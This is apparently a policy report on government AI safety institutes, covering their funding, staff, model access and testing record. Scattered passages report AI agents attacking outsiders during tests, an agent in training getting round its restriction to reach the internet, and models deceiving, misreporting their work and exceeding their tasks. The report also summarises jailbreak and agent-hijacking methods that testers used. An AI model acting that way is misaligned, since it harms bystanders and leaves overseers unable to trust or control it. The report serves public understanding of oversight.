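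Canada's institute works largely by funding and directing research at outside institutions. France's brings together existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computing institute Inria, but is not a legal entity itself. India's operates through a network of universities and other partners.

A body that only awards grants isn't an AI safety institute in the sense used here, because it has no staff to test a model that a company offers. Coordinating bodies are harder to classify. If France's cybersecurity agency tests a model as part of the French institute's programme, the French government has tested it, whatever the legal arrangement. But a coordinating body may be weaker in an emergency, because it has to ask several organisations to release their staff.

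The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models and also funds research. The first round of its alignment grants went to 60 projects, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

Few of these bodies have access to models before release. In August 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that only Britain and the United States had such access to frontier models. An institute elsewhere can still do useful work on released models, but its warnings will usually come too late to affect the release.

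### AISI's place in government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry rather than a separate public body. Besides doing research, it says it aims to influence how companies develop AI and to shape policy around the world.

No Act of Parliament established AISI, and ministers can change its direction without one, as they did when they renamed it in 2025. A later government could also close it without an Act.

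Being inside a ministry gives AISI a short route to the people who make decisions. Within a day, MPs heard the Prime Minister quote the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell. But AISI published the letter because he asked, and a prime minister who would find such a letter embarrassing could choose not to ask.

In June 2023, before the institute existed, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic offered the British government "early or priority access" to their models, but did not make clear what they would share. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) warned that, without a legal framework, the companies could influence the government's approach to safety.

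AISI has since made agreements with individual companies, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026 on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. These agreements are voluntary. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that AISI can't compel a company to share a model and that only legislation could change this.

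Companies have reasons to cooperate. AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and developers would generally rather learn of a weakness from AISI than from a criminal exploiting it. AISI and a company can also agree on a new kind of test without waiting for a change in the law.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not asked for powers over developers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) says it wants to develop best practice with the companies, which could later inform formal standards, and is not trying to mandate requirements. The paper also says that risks are now appearing earlier, while developers are still building their models. A tester who sees only the nearly finished model will miss some of these risks, so AISI will need companies to volunteer more than they have so far.

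### The 2026 access dispute

In June 2026, American officials temporarily barred foreign nationals, even those working for American AI companies, from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after discovering a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. By August, Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the latest models. These details come from a Financial Times report summarised in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

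On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI did not receive the model, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. In a letter published that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model.

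AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the problem didn't yet extend to every American company. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the model to be withheld, but they had no confirmation.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose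 account appeared in Business Standard.

A reasonable argument for a short American review is that if a new model can break into well-defended networks, the government of the country that produced it will want time to repair its own. But British networks need repairing too, and AISI was one of the few foreign bodies with experience of handling such models. AISI's accident in July, when agents in its tests attacked strangers on the internet, would have been a better reason for caution. The claim of a standing policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra, unless American agencies had already finished reviewing it.

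On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

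Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, measured between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days if counted from its launch to the reported reversal. It may have been longer, because the only model Narayan named came from Google, which the reported request hadn't covered. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much testing AISI missed, but AISI certainly lost the chance to examine Mythos 5.1 before its release.

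The dispute showed that AISI needs goodwill from the American government as well as from the companies. Narayan acknowledged this when he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Dependence on goodwill may also affect what a tester publishes, because a tester who needs an invitation every time has a reason to be tactful. METR's investigators admitted to a similar concern when they wrote about OpenAI. AISI published its account of Mythos 5 attacking real people and organisations shortly before the news about Mythos 5.1 broke. Nothing suggests that Anthropic withheld the next model in response, and pressure from Washington is a much more likely explanation.

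### Whether a law would help

British politicians had begun to discuss compulsory testing before the dispute. Narayan told Reuters in August that the government would consider regulation if it was the best way to protect the public. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a law on AI, an independent oversight body and a statutory footing for AISI. OpenAI has said that AISI should have a central role in any new British regime.

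*Guardrails for Growth*, the report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, including no legal power to access models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims and no compulsory incident reporting. MPs had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service already in use.

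A statutory footing would make it harder for ministers to close or redirect AISI, but wouldn't by itself give the institute access to any company's models. A right of access would let AISI test a model against the developer's wishes, without giving anyone the power to stop its release.

Keeping AISI separate from the regulator may help it get information from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI lists of known weaknesses in their filters, and they might be less frank with people who could fine them. But the regulator would need much the same scarce experts as AISI. If it couldn't hire them, it would depend on AISI's evidence, and companies would soon realise that what they told AISI might lead to an order from the regulator.

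A British access law would probably not have given British testers access to Mythos 5.1. Parliament can make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't selling this one there. If Britain had required access while the US government forbade it, an American company would almost certainly have obeyed the US government and kept its model out of the British market. A law would help more where the company itself was refusing access. It would also protect cooperative companies from rivals that avoid the delay and embarrassment of outside testing.

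Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making AISI less dependent on early access. It could develop Inspect, its testing software, into an industry standard, and help the government set requirements for the testing services it buys for critical infrastructure. It could also research ways to verify what AI developers are doing and to trace agents' actions. They accept that supporting the British testing industry would take AISI beyond its current remit and that too many tasks would overstretch its technical staff.

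This work would be valuable even if companies stopped sharing their models. It wouldn't replace testing, because somebody still has to examine each new model, and a government that loses early access will learn about a dangerous capability later than it does now.

### The Prime Minister's plans

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that he would set up and chair a Cabinet committee on AI. He also said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

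The compact would rest on four "guardrails", which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

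Most of this corresponds to the monitoring, openness and alignment checking that governments are being asked to fund, but none of it is binding yet. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but this doesn't change AISI's powers. The cyber security and resilience bill he promised to pass toughens the rules for essential services and extends them to data centres and IT suppliers. It is mainly about protecting organisations from attack, and Downing Street didn't describe it as a way of giving AISI access to models.

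Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. That could help governments that can't build their own testing team, but they would then share AISI's dependence on American companies and American permission.

Downing Street promised that, before the G20 meeting in Miami in December, AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion. The details don't appear to have come out in the first days of the month. Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards* reported that on 3 December Narayan was still talking about standards that Britain would develop with India and other countries. A draft could still come out before the meeting, but it would be a starting point for negotiation.

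Politico's reporting, summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, suggests that Britain will probably avoid a major step in Miami and begin private talks instead. Few people know what form the compact will take. Burnham needs the agreement of both the United States and China, and President Trump has already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

Burnham has said the world can't wait for the Manchester summit before acting, according to The Standard's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If AISI is right that AI progress could speed up as early as 2027, an agreement reached that November might come too late to manage the change. The standards could be useful sooner, since companies can adopt them without a treaty.

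### The American centre moves towards the White House

The American testing centre also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, but it doesn't need a foreign government's permission to see their models. Its difficulties have more to do with its purpose and independence.

When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in 2025, it gave the centre a more national purpose, which the centre kept when it later became CAISSI. Its duties include assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries and representing American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. AISI sometimes represents British interests too, but Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" between countries, and CAISSI's duties would make that role difficult for the American centre.

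The Associated Press found that the centre also lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Unpublished test results can still inform the government, but outside researchers can't check the methods, and other countries can't use the findings unless the Americans share them.

CAISSI still issues guidance. On 16 October, it joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. The attack on Hugging Face and AISI's accident in July would both fit that definition.

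The advice is fairly specific, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* shows. Developers should let agents reach only approved parts of a network and should have people and AI systems try to defeat the monitors. They should also decide in advance when to shut an agent down. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had no rule for when to stop its tests. Before restarting an agent after an incident, developers should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work.

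Developers are not required to follow any of this. A week earlier, a new White House task force had said that companies must report security incidents involving their models. The practices call for developers to meet any existing legal duties and to share other details with CAISSI and the NSA voluntarily.

The White House has meanwhile been gaining control of the centre. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by The Information that CNA relayed. Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models from AISI, the centre's closest foreign partner.

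A White House official defended the move by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The argument has some force, because CAISSI has a role in the administration's system for testing frontier models before release, and a test result is more likely to affect a release if people who can influence the developer read it in time. A small office inside a standards agency could find a serious danger and struggle to get anyone's attention.

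Political appointees could influence what the centre tests and reports. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, so staff who work for his advisers may hesitate to give one. They could also come under pressure to make American models look good or to find fault with Chinese ones. Regular publication would make such interference easier to spot.

Moving to the White House could make the centre more influential but less trustworthy. Its officials might persuade a company to delay a dangerous model but have less freedom to tell the public why. A law could reduce this conflict by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish its methods, except for secrets that would help an attacker. The current president introduced this arrangement, and for now the next could reverse it just as easily.

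### The international network

The institutes also work together through a network that began in 2024. It has dropped "Safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States as members, but not India or China.

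Members test models together partly to improve the tests. In a joint exercise in July 2025, they examined how to evaluate agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. A test that works well in English may miss a failure in Japanese or Swahili, and institutes in different countries are well placed to check for this. If two institutes get different results from the same model, they can also check whether the model or the testing software caused the difference.

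At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, members of the network showed each other their tools, discussed the difficulties of testing agents, and completed the network's first guidance on best practice. Agreed methods would spare companies from repeating similar tests for ten governments and make it harder for a company to dismiss one country's result as peculiar to that country's testers.

Most testing before release has happened outside the full network. Britain and the United States signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access. By the end of that year, they had examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Britain has since signed an agreement with Australia's institute and issued a joint statement with Germany, both covering research and cooperation.

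Neither the network nor the 2024 agreement gave AISI a dependable right to see American models. In September 2026, while both governments belonged to the network, the US government asked companies to keep their new models from the UK government.

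## Budgets, staff and computing power

Britain appears to spend far more on its institute than other governments spend on theirs. *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute (AISI), calls AISI the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI. That is probably true, but it is hard to say what any institute costs. A government usually announces a sum, then plans how much a given body will get in each year, then spends it. Most public figures come from the first two stages.

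### Announced, planned and spent

In October 2025 AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out its research budgets to the end of the decade. It allocated AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The ministry says these figures are a guide and may not match its final spending, because it can move money between years and programmes.

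The £240 million is almost certainly the same money that the government had announced for AISI four months earlier. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025) lists it as part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan, so adding the two announcements together would count it twice.

DSIT says that £60 million a year will maintain AISI's current operations, but that is 9% less than AISI's budget for 2025/26. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, a real cut of about 16%. DSIT's total research budget grows in real terms over the same period. In June 2026, AISI's website still listed £66 million a year, though the lower figure had applied since April.

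The government then changed course and promised AISI an additional £120 million on 24 October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Budget included the sum a few days later. The Treasury's announcement gives a yearly figure for research on how AI will affect jobs, but only a total for AISI.

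AISI's annual budget depends heavily on the missing dates. If AISI receives the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it receives everything in the first of those years, it will have £180 million and then drop back to £60 million, which would be an awkward way to pay for permanent staff. Either way, its total for the four years to March 2030 would be £360 million, or 50% more than planned. Spreading the money beyond March 2030 would make the increase smaller.

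The American centre, CAISSI, has much less. An Associated Press report from late November 2026, carried by WSOC-TV (2026), put its allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That ratio fits the planned £60 million, which was worth about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so it seems to leave out the new £120 million. If AISI's budget reached £100 million a year, CAISSI would have about one-thirteenth as much.

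| Institute | Amount | Period | Kind of figure | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £66 million | 2025/26 | Planned | Over 100 technical staff in 2026, plus others | DSIT; AI Security Institute for staff |
| UK | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned | — | DSIT |
| UK | £120 million extra | Not stated | Announced | — | HM Treasury |
| US | About $10 million a year | Current in November 2026 | Allocated | — | WSOC-TV |
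| Canada | C$50 million, or C$10 million a year on average | Five years | Announced | — | Canadian government |
| EU AI Office, Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | — | — | — | — | — |

A dash marks a missing figure, not a budget or staff of zero. None of the amounts shows what an institute actually spent.

Even complete figures would be hard to compare. The Japanese and South Korean institutes are housed in larger state bodies, which may cover offices, computers and administrators that a separate institute would have to pay for itself. The EU AI Office's budget also has to cover enforcing the AI Act, which AISI doesn't do. Canada's institute works mainly through outside researchers, so a count of its own staff would understate how many people it funds.

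### Researchers and their pay

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, as well as people who work on policy, operations and strategy. Its pay is unusual for the civil service because a "technical talent allowance" can exceed the base salary. An AI Security Institute advertisement for research scientists offers £85,000 to £95,000 at "Level 4", including a base salary of £42,495, with the allowance making up the rest. One level down, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the total is £65,000 to £75,000 on a base of £35,720. The allowance is ordinary pay, which staff can spend as they like.

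Without the allowance, AISI would struggle to compete even with other public research bodies. In 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post in its defence and security team at £45,505 to £51,241. AISI's Level 4 pay is nearly double that with the allowance, but would be lower than that without it, though the two jobs may not be equally senior.

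AI companies are much tougher competition. The leading ones often pay experienced researchers several times what AISI offers at Level 4, partly in shares. Paying 100 researchers £300,000 each to match such offers would cost AISI £30 million a year, half its planned budget, before pensions and employer's taxes, and the companies could then raise their offers again.

Besides pay, AISI can offer access to ministers and the chance to test several companies' models. But it can't hire everyone who would accept the pay, because some posts need security clearance. AISI says applicants for clearance usually need at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. An engineer who has just moved to Britain could do much of AISI's work but would have trouble getting a post that involves the most sensitive information.

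Pay probably takes a smaller share of the budget than one might expect. If AISI had 150 technical staff earning an average of £100,000, and pensions and employer's taxes added 30%, they would cost £19.5 million a year, or about a third of a £60 million budget. These figures are invented, but they suggest that much of the budget would be left for other staff, computing, secure systems and outside contracts.

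### Computing, and the price of a rare failure

A full-length attempt on AISI's simulated corporate network costs about $85 with either of the Anthropic Opus models that AISI priced, so any institute could afford ten attempts, at about $850.

Looking for rare misbehaviour is different. A behaviour with probability p takes about 3/p runs to find, so the cost is

cost ≈ (3/p) × price of one run

At $85 a run, testing one model for a single behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs would cost about $2.6 million. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 runs, the test would cost about $25.5 million, which is nearly a third of AISI's planned yearly budget and more than twice the American centre's. Most alignment tests are shorter and cheaper than a full network attack, and large customers may get a discount. But the price per run excludes the cost of having another model grade the records and people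 check them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing outside its own budget, through the national AI Research Resource and the government's programme for the largest supercomputers. In 2023, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* named the Isambard-AI supercomputer as the AI Research Resource. The government has since promised to expand the resource's capacity twentyfold.

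Adding the £1.5 billion to AISI's £60 million would overstate the institute's resources, because other researchers share the machines. AISI can use them to run open-weight models, train models with planted faults for auditing games, or study how a behaviour develops during training. But it can't run Claude or GPT-6 Astra on them unless the developer hands over the weights. Otherwise it has to use computers that the developer controls or has approved, however large the public supercomputer is.

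Secure systems are another unavoidable cost, because testers handle unprotected models and lists of their weaknesses. The live monitoring that AISI promised after its accident in July 2026 will also need people and software, but AISI hasn't said how much it will cost.

### Grants and the share for alignment

AISI also pays researchers outside government. Its main alignment scheme, the Alignment Project, funds work on making models behave as intended and on checking that they do. The first round supported 60 projects. AISI says its grants for research on solutions total more than £15 million. If £15 million had gone to those 60 projects, the average would be £250,000, enough to pay a couple of researchers for a year or two.

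The real average may be higher or lower, since AISI's figure covers several kinds of risk. AISI also says it can "mobilize" the £15 million, so some of the money may come from outside its own budget.

A separate Challenge Fund has £5 million for research on topics such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* lists a maximum grant of £200,000, so the fund could support at least 25 projects.

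Grants let AISI pay for mathematicians or computer scientists who don't want to join the civil service. If a line of research fails, AISI can stop funding it without dismissing anyone. Grants are less useful for testing a new model in the week before its release, when AISI needs people who already have clearance and know the tools.

AISI lists seven research areas, including cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment and control, but gives no budget for any of them, so it isn't possible to say how much it spends on alignment. Any split would be partly arbitrary because some work falls under more than one area. For example, AISI's test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software projects without being asked was an alignment evaluation that relied on a cyber team's skills and equipment.

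The October 2026 Budget does give a rough upper limit for the new money. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association for Britain's technology industry, counts more than £415 million for AI security:

| Purpose | New money | Share of £415 million |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab | £165 million | 40% |
| Cyber defence, in two programmes | £130 million | 31% |
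| AISI, for all its research areas | £120 million | 29% |

Alignment could therefore receive at most 29% of this money, and only if AISI spent its whole increase on it, which it won't. The biological and cyber money pays for things like disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and tools that find weak points in important computer systems. These may well be worth having, but they protect people against attacks and outbreaks and don't show whether an AI model can be trusted.

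Professional Security also reports £40 million, not included in the table, for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. The unit's work is closer to alignment than most of the cyber spending, since it deals with agents that do things nobody asked for, but the unit would usually start work after something had gone wrong.

### How large the budgets are

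AISI and the American centre only have to test AI systems, so comparing their budgets with the cost of building one exaggerates how underfunded they are. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. AISI's planned budget is about $80 million a year, and the American centre's $10 million would cover a few per cent of the cost at most. But AISI was able to show how capable Claude Mythos Preview was with ten attempts on one simulated network.

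The comparison can mislead in the other direction too. A developer builds its model once, but AISI has to test models from several companies, often with only days for each, and test them again when they change. It would be fairer to compare AISI's budget with what a developer spends on testing its own models' alignment, but companies rarely separate this spending from the rest of their research.

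Nuclear power is a more natural comparison for public inspection. The American nuclear regulator's budget has recently been a little over $900 million a year, about ninety times the American AI centre's allocation and eleven times AISI's planned budget.

The budgets differ mostly because the agencies do different jobs. The nuclear regulator licenses reactors, inspects them for decades, and oversees radioactive material in places such as hospitals, while AISI and the American centre don't license anything. The nuclear industry also pays most of its regulator's costs through fees, whereas taxpayers fund AISI, so the gap in budgets is weak evidence of how much governments care about each risk. Reactors also fail in known ways, but a government that tried to spend $900 million a year on checking AI models today would have trouble finding enough qualified people or reliable tests.

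Comparisons within the British budget avoid differences in currency and accounting. For 2026/27, DSIT plans £131 million for the National Measurement System, the laboratories that keep the country's measurement standards, and £327 million for the Met Office, the national weather service. AISI's £60 million is less than half of the measurement budget and under a fifth of the Met Office's. The laboratories and the Met Office need expensive equipment and serve far more users than AISI, so this doesn't prove that AISI is underfunded. But AISI is also trying to establish a science of measurement, and the AI systems it studies change every few months.

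The 2025 Spending Review also provided up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies, about twice what AISI was due to receive. The two sums aren't fully comparable, because investments in companies may earn a return, unlike spending on tests.

### What the companies supply

Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, said in an interview that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework" (quoted in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). AISI's testers don't work for the companies but depend on them for much of what they need.

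Access to models matters most, and AISI can't buy it with a larger budget. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. In September Anthropic left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1. The institute had the same staff and computers as before, but it couldn't test the model without access.

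METR received about $400,000 worth of free model use from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The British government has now accepted the same kind of help for the new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits, twice the £100 million that the government is contributing. At face value, the full amount is worth more than three years of AISI's planned budget.

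The credits are worth less than that in practice. They can't be spent on a biologist's salary or laboratory rent, only on the issuing company's models. The company sets the price of using those models, so it decides how much use a credit buys, and providing the service probably costs it less than the advertised price. It also gains a prominent public customer that will build its tools and habits around the models and may have to start paying when the credits run out.

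The government now benefits greatly from two companies whose models it tests through AISI. The donated models go to a separate lab, and there is nothing improper about using them to look for signs of an epidemic. But if AISI found a serious fault in one of the companies' models, ministers might have to criticise a company that was supplying most of that lab's resources. Written terms that guaranteed the credits whatever AISI published would reduce that pressure, and so would paying for model use out of AISI's own budget, at least for its most sensitive tests. AISI advertises priority access to the leading models but doesn't say whether it pays to use them.

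techUK, the industry's British trade association, supports a larger AISI. It asked for more money for the institute before the Budget and called the increase a "welcome win". A respected public tester may make customers more willing to buy AI products, though companies might be less enthusiastic if the institute often advised against releasing their models.

AISI also recruits from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People with this experience know what to ask for and can tell when an answer is incomplete. A competent institute would be very hard to build without them, because much of the work on frontier models happens inside a few companies.

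AISI staff who came from AI companies may want to go back. A researcher on £90,000 who is testing a company's model may know that the company would pay several times as much, and may hesitate to embarrass a possible employer. AISI could keep people away from tests of companies they have recently left or are talking to about a job. But there are few leading developers, and only a few people can run some of the tests, so AISI might not always have anyone else to assign.

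## Whether more public money is justified

The case for giving AI safety institutes more money depends on five claims, though advocates seldom set them out:

- Developers left to themselves check too little or report too little.
- Government testers find faults that developers missed.
- These findings change what companies or ministers do.
- The state is better placed to do the work than non-profits or private auditors.
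- The work is short of money, more than it is short of access to models or reliable methods.

The case for more public money depends on all of them. An institute could be excellent at finding faults and still make no difference because nobody acted on its findings. It could also be well worth having without needing a larger budget.

### Whether developers check and report enough

A company has good reasons to test its own models, since customers won't keep paying for an agent that deletes their files. But some of the harm from a bad model falls on people who aren't customers. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, which another month of testing would prevent. The accident would cost the company £1 billion and everybody else £19 billion, and the delay would cost the company £50 million. Waiting would prevent an average of £10 million in losses to the company, which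 is less than the delay would cost, so it releases the model. Waiting would have prevented an average of £200 million in losses to society as a whole. The figures are invented, but Hugging Face suffered this kind of harm in July 2026, when a test it had no part in led to a break-in.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the best evidence on the other side. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, but changed course in late September because of its own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,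 said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would persist in something unsafe. It paused the release just before its annual developer conference, though no law required it to, which shows that developers don't release everything they build.

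But one shelved model is weak evidence of how companies usually behave. OpenAI was under unusual pressure that month. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, had got round a restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, Mint reports, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI says that agent wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra. The public also tends to hear more about models that companies hold back, because a company that released a model despite similar test results would have little reason to say so. And the model failed to meet a standard that OpenAI had set itself and could lower.

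The evidence that developers report too little is stronger. Governments mostly receive documents that companies write about themselves, and companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. In March 2026, a member of Parliament asked how AISI gets systematic information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) described close cooperation with developers but named no reporting system. It is less certain that developers check too little, and this surely varies between companies. Even OpenAI, which tests extensively, left its riskiest cybersecurity tests unmonitored.

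### What government testers have found

Much of the evidence dates from 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the British and American institutes.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes an attack by CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites the user had logged into. Finding the attack took knowledge of both ordinary computer security and language models.

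From May 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards on many harmful requests. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described settings in which harmful material could pass in or out of the product without triggering OpenAI's moderation.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account of the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks. Testers from the two institutes got past early versions in several ways, including disguising harmful requests and splitting them into harmless-looking pieces. They also built a program that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one by improving it step by step.

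Both accounts come from companies that had reason to please the two governments, and the other accounts of this work rely on what the companies said. NIST and the AI Security Institute referred readers to the company posts, and CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported the companies' statements. Still, a company has little reason to invent embarrassing flaws in its own products, so the flaws were probably real. It is harder to judge how serious they were without the testers' original reports.

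The British government's totals are less informative. DSIT (2026) says in its annual report for 2025/26 that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite the same report, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and Narayan told Parliament that developers had fixed "a large number". In a count like this, a small configuration error counts as much as a jailbreak that works on everything, and DSIT is also reporting on its own institute.

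The companies might have found some of these faults anyway. OpenAI tested its biological safeguards for more than 5,000 hours in three campaigns, and Anthropic invites reports through public bug bounties. OpenAI also gave AISI help that criminals don't get, by showing it the reasoning of the models that monitor users and switching off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI points out that some of the failures would have been much harder for attackers to find without this help. By the end, AISI thought that anyone developing a universal jailbreak would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban them before they finished.

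That last judgement came after months of repairs, however, and AISI's findings had prompted many of them. Testers with privileged access can also find a weakness before criminals do, which is a good reason to grant that access. The evidence that government testers find faults in safeguards is therefore fairly strong, even allowing for who is reporting it.

There is much less evidence on alignment. The main example is AISI's finding, published on 28 September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own test with a planted target, Astra had attacked nothing outside its task. Here a government tester found an alignment fault that the developer's tests didn't reveal, but it would take more cases to show that AISI can do this regularly.

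### Whether the findings change anything

The best-documented results of outside testing are repairs.

| Finding | Found by | What followed | Account from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | OpenAI fixed them within one business day | OpenAI |
| More than a dozen reports on biological safeguards | AISI | OpenAI changed the product, its enforcement and the training of its filters | OpenAI |
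| A universal jailbreak | CAISI and AISI | Anthropic restructured its safeguards | Anthropic |
| Agents that Anthropic's monitors missed | METR | Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours | METR |
| Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations | AISI | No publicly known delay or restriction | — |

Anthropic's restructuring is the most impressive of these, because the company redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking only the jailbreak it had been shown. A test that leads to a change like that probably protects later models too.

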